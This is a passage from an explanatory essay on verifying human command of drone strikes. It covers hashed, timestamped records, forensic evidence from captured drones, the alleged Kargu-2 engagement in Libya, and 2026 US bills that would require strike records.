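If one clock is half a second fast and the other half a second slow, the recorded gap between order and shot is off by one second. In the first launch, the shot came at least 0.4 seconds after the order, which supports human command. In the second, the missile left at least 0.8 seconds before the order, so the recorded order cannot have caused the shot. The third launch is inconclusive because the shot may have come anywhere from 0.7 seconds before the order to 1.3 seconds after it. Better clocks would settle the third case, but devices that take their time from satellite signals may have trouble under jamming.

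If the weapon's box shows a fourth shot but contains no identifier from the console, the drone may have fired on its own, or jamming may have cut the link just after a proper order. A matching order in the console's box would favour the second explanation, but the proof of contact would still be missing.

One-way attack drones are harder to check because the recording box is destroyed with the weapon. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station immediately before the attack, and that the station calculate both hashes. But jamming often cuts the link before the drone strikes. If the link is lost just after the pilot locks on, the station has a valid order but no record of the rest of the flight, during which the tracker may have switched from the selected launcher to a lorry.

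### What a valid record can prove

If the codes match and the times are in the right order, inspectors know that the record has not changed since the box stamped it and that the console registered an order before the weapon fired. This does not quite prove that the order caused the shot, because software could be programmed to fire at the same moment whether or not an order arrived.

Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is also difficult to prove that a particular person gave the order. A physical key shows only whose key was in the console, and a video of the operator's hands doesn't show a face. With a brain-computer interface (BCI), the operator doesn't use their hands, so a video of them can't show that the operator gave the order. This strengthens the case for banning BCI control.

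The record cannot prove that the operator understood the target or made a judgement about it. The operator who watched the road for 15 minutes and the one who had only just arrived would both produce valid records, which might even be identical because the primary record starts just before the selection. Preserving the whole shift and including the commander's screen would help investigators see at least whether there was anything to base a judgement on. If the screen showed a two-pixel vehicle and a label for four seconds, the operator had little information besides the label.

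### Secrecy and forgery

States might object that the records would reveal their tactics and the quality of their sensors. Gubrud and Altmann reply that each state would keep its own records, and that a thief who stole the organisation's database would find "only strings of gibberish". Altmann adds that states would hand over the original data only once it no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps after several months.

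The hashes are stored with time stamps, however, so a stolen database would show how many attacks each console had ordered and when, which would be of some use to an enemy. Gubrud and Altmann also expect states to reveal selected details of an attack. If a single hash covers the whole record, blacking out one secret reading changes the hash and the check fails. The system would have to hash each stream or each second of video separately, so that a state could withhold one part and still prove that the others were authentic.

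Hashing makes it very difficult to forge a record afterward. A government that learns on Tuesday that Monday's strike hit a school cannot replace the video, because the box timestamped the original's hash on Monday. The government could still feed the console a false record during the attack, but the forged video would have to match the weapon's data from the same road at the same moment.

A state could cheat more easily by keeping armed drones that it never registered or fitted with glass boxes. To counter this, Altmann proposes inspecting bases, observing manoeuvres, and searching for witnesses and online footage. A state could also pay somebody to press the button whenever a light comes on, which would produce a flawless record of a real human act for each attack. Altmann concedes that researchers still need to study cheating systematically. He considers the scheme's cost negligible, since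 armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks, and thinks the main obstacle is a lack of political will.

### Evidence from captured drones

The evidence trail depends on the cooperation of the state that fired. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, looks for evidence that others can gather without that cooperation. Ukraine and Russia lose drones in huge numbers, and investigators can search the wreckage for flight logs, images and components. A drone that cannot receive remote commands probably operated autonomously. A drone that reacts faster than any human could, or hundreds of drones that adapt together to events around them, would also be suspicious.

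Some of these clues are more reliable than others. Kallenborn notes that a large formation may be following GPS routes that people programmed in advance. Slow reactions don't show that a person was involved, because a designer can add a two-second delay. Kallenborn also considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomy. He seems to give this too much weight, since he also notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets, and the Harpy picks out its own radar targets without such chips. Investigators may also find that a military drone has encrypted its data or destroyed itself.

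Forensics mostly shows what a weapon was capable of, so it could expose an unregistered drone with no glass box. It is much worse at showing whether a human ordered a particular attack. A United Nations report in March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. A stamped order from a console would have been good evidence for his denial.

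### Records without a treaty

States can keep such records without a treaty, and two American bills from June 2026 would require them. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Mark Kelly introduced in the U.S. Senate, would require records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions "to the maximum extent practicable". Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require similar records without that qualification, and would require them to be protected against tampering. Its interface rule would require designers to clearly separate the actions the operator must perform from those the weapon will perform. The committee's draft of the defence act also includes records of target selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association.

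Schiff's bill would hold a commander accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements". But it defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system. That could be a general who never hears about the launcher. Gubrud and Altmann would instead require the commander to supply a key before the weapon will work.

Neither Kelly's bill nor the record-keeping clause in Schiff's requires the Pentagon to give hashes of its records to anyone outside the department. Without those hashes, an outsider who received a record could not tell whether somebody had edited it. Altmann suggests that states could give their hashes to a trusted intermediary as a confidence-building measure before any treaty exists. The intermediary would learn only the number and timing of the attacks, and could later confirm that a record was authentic.
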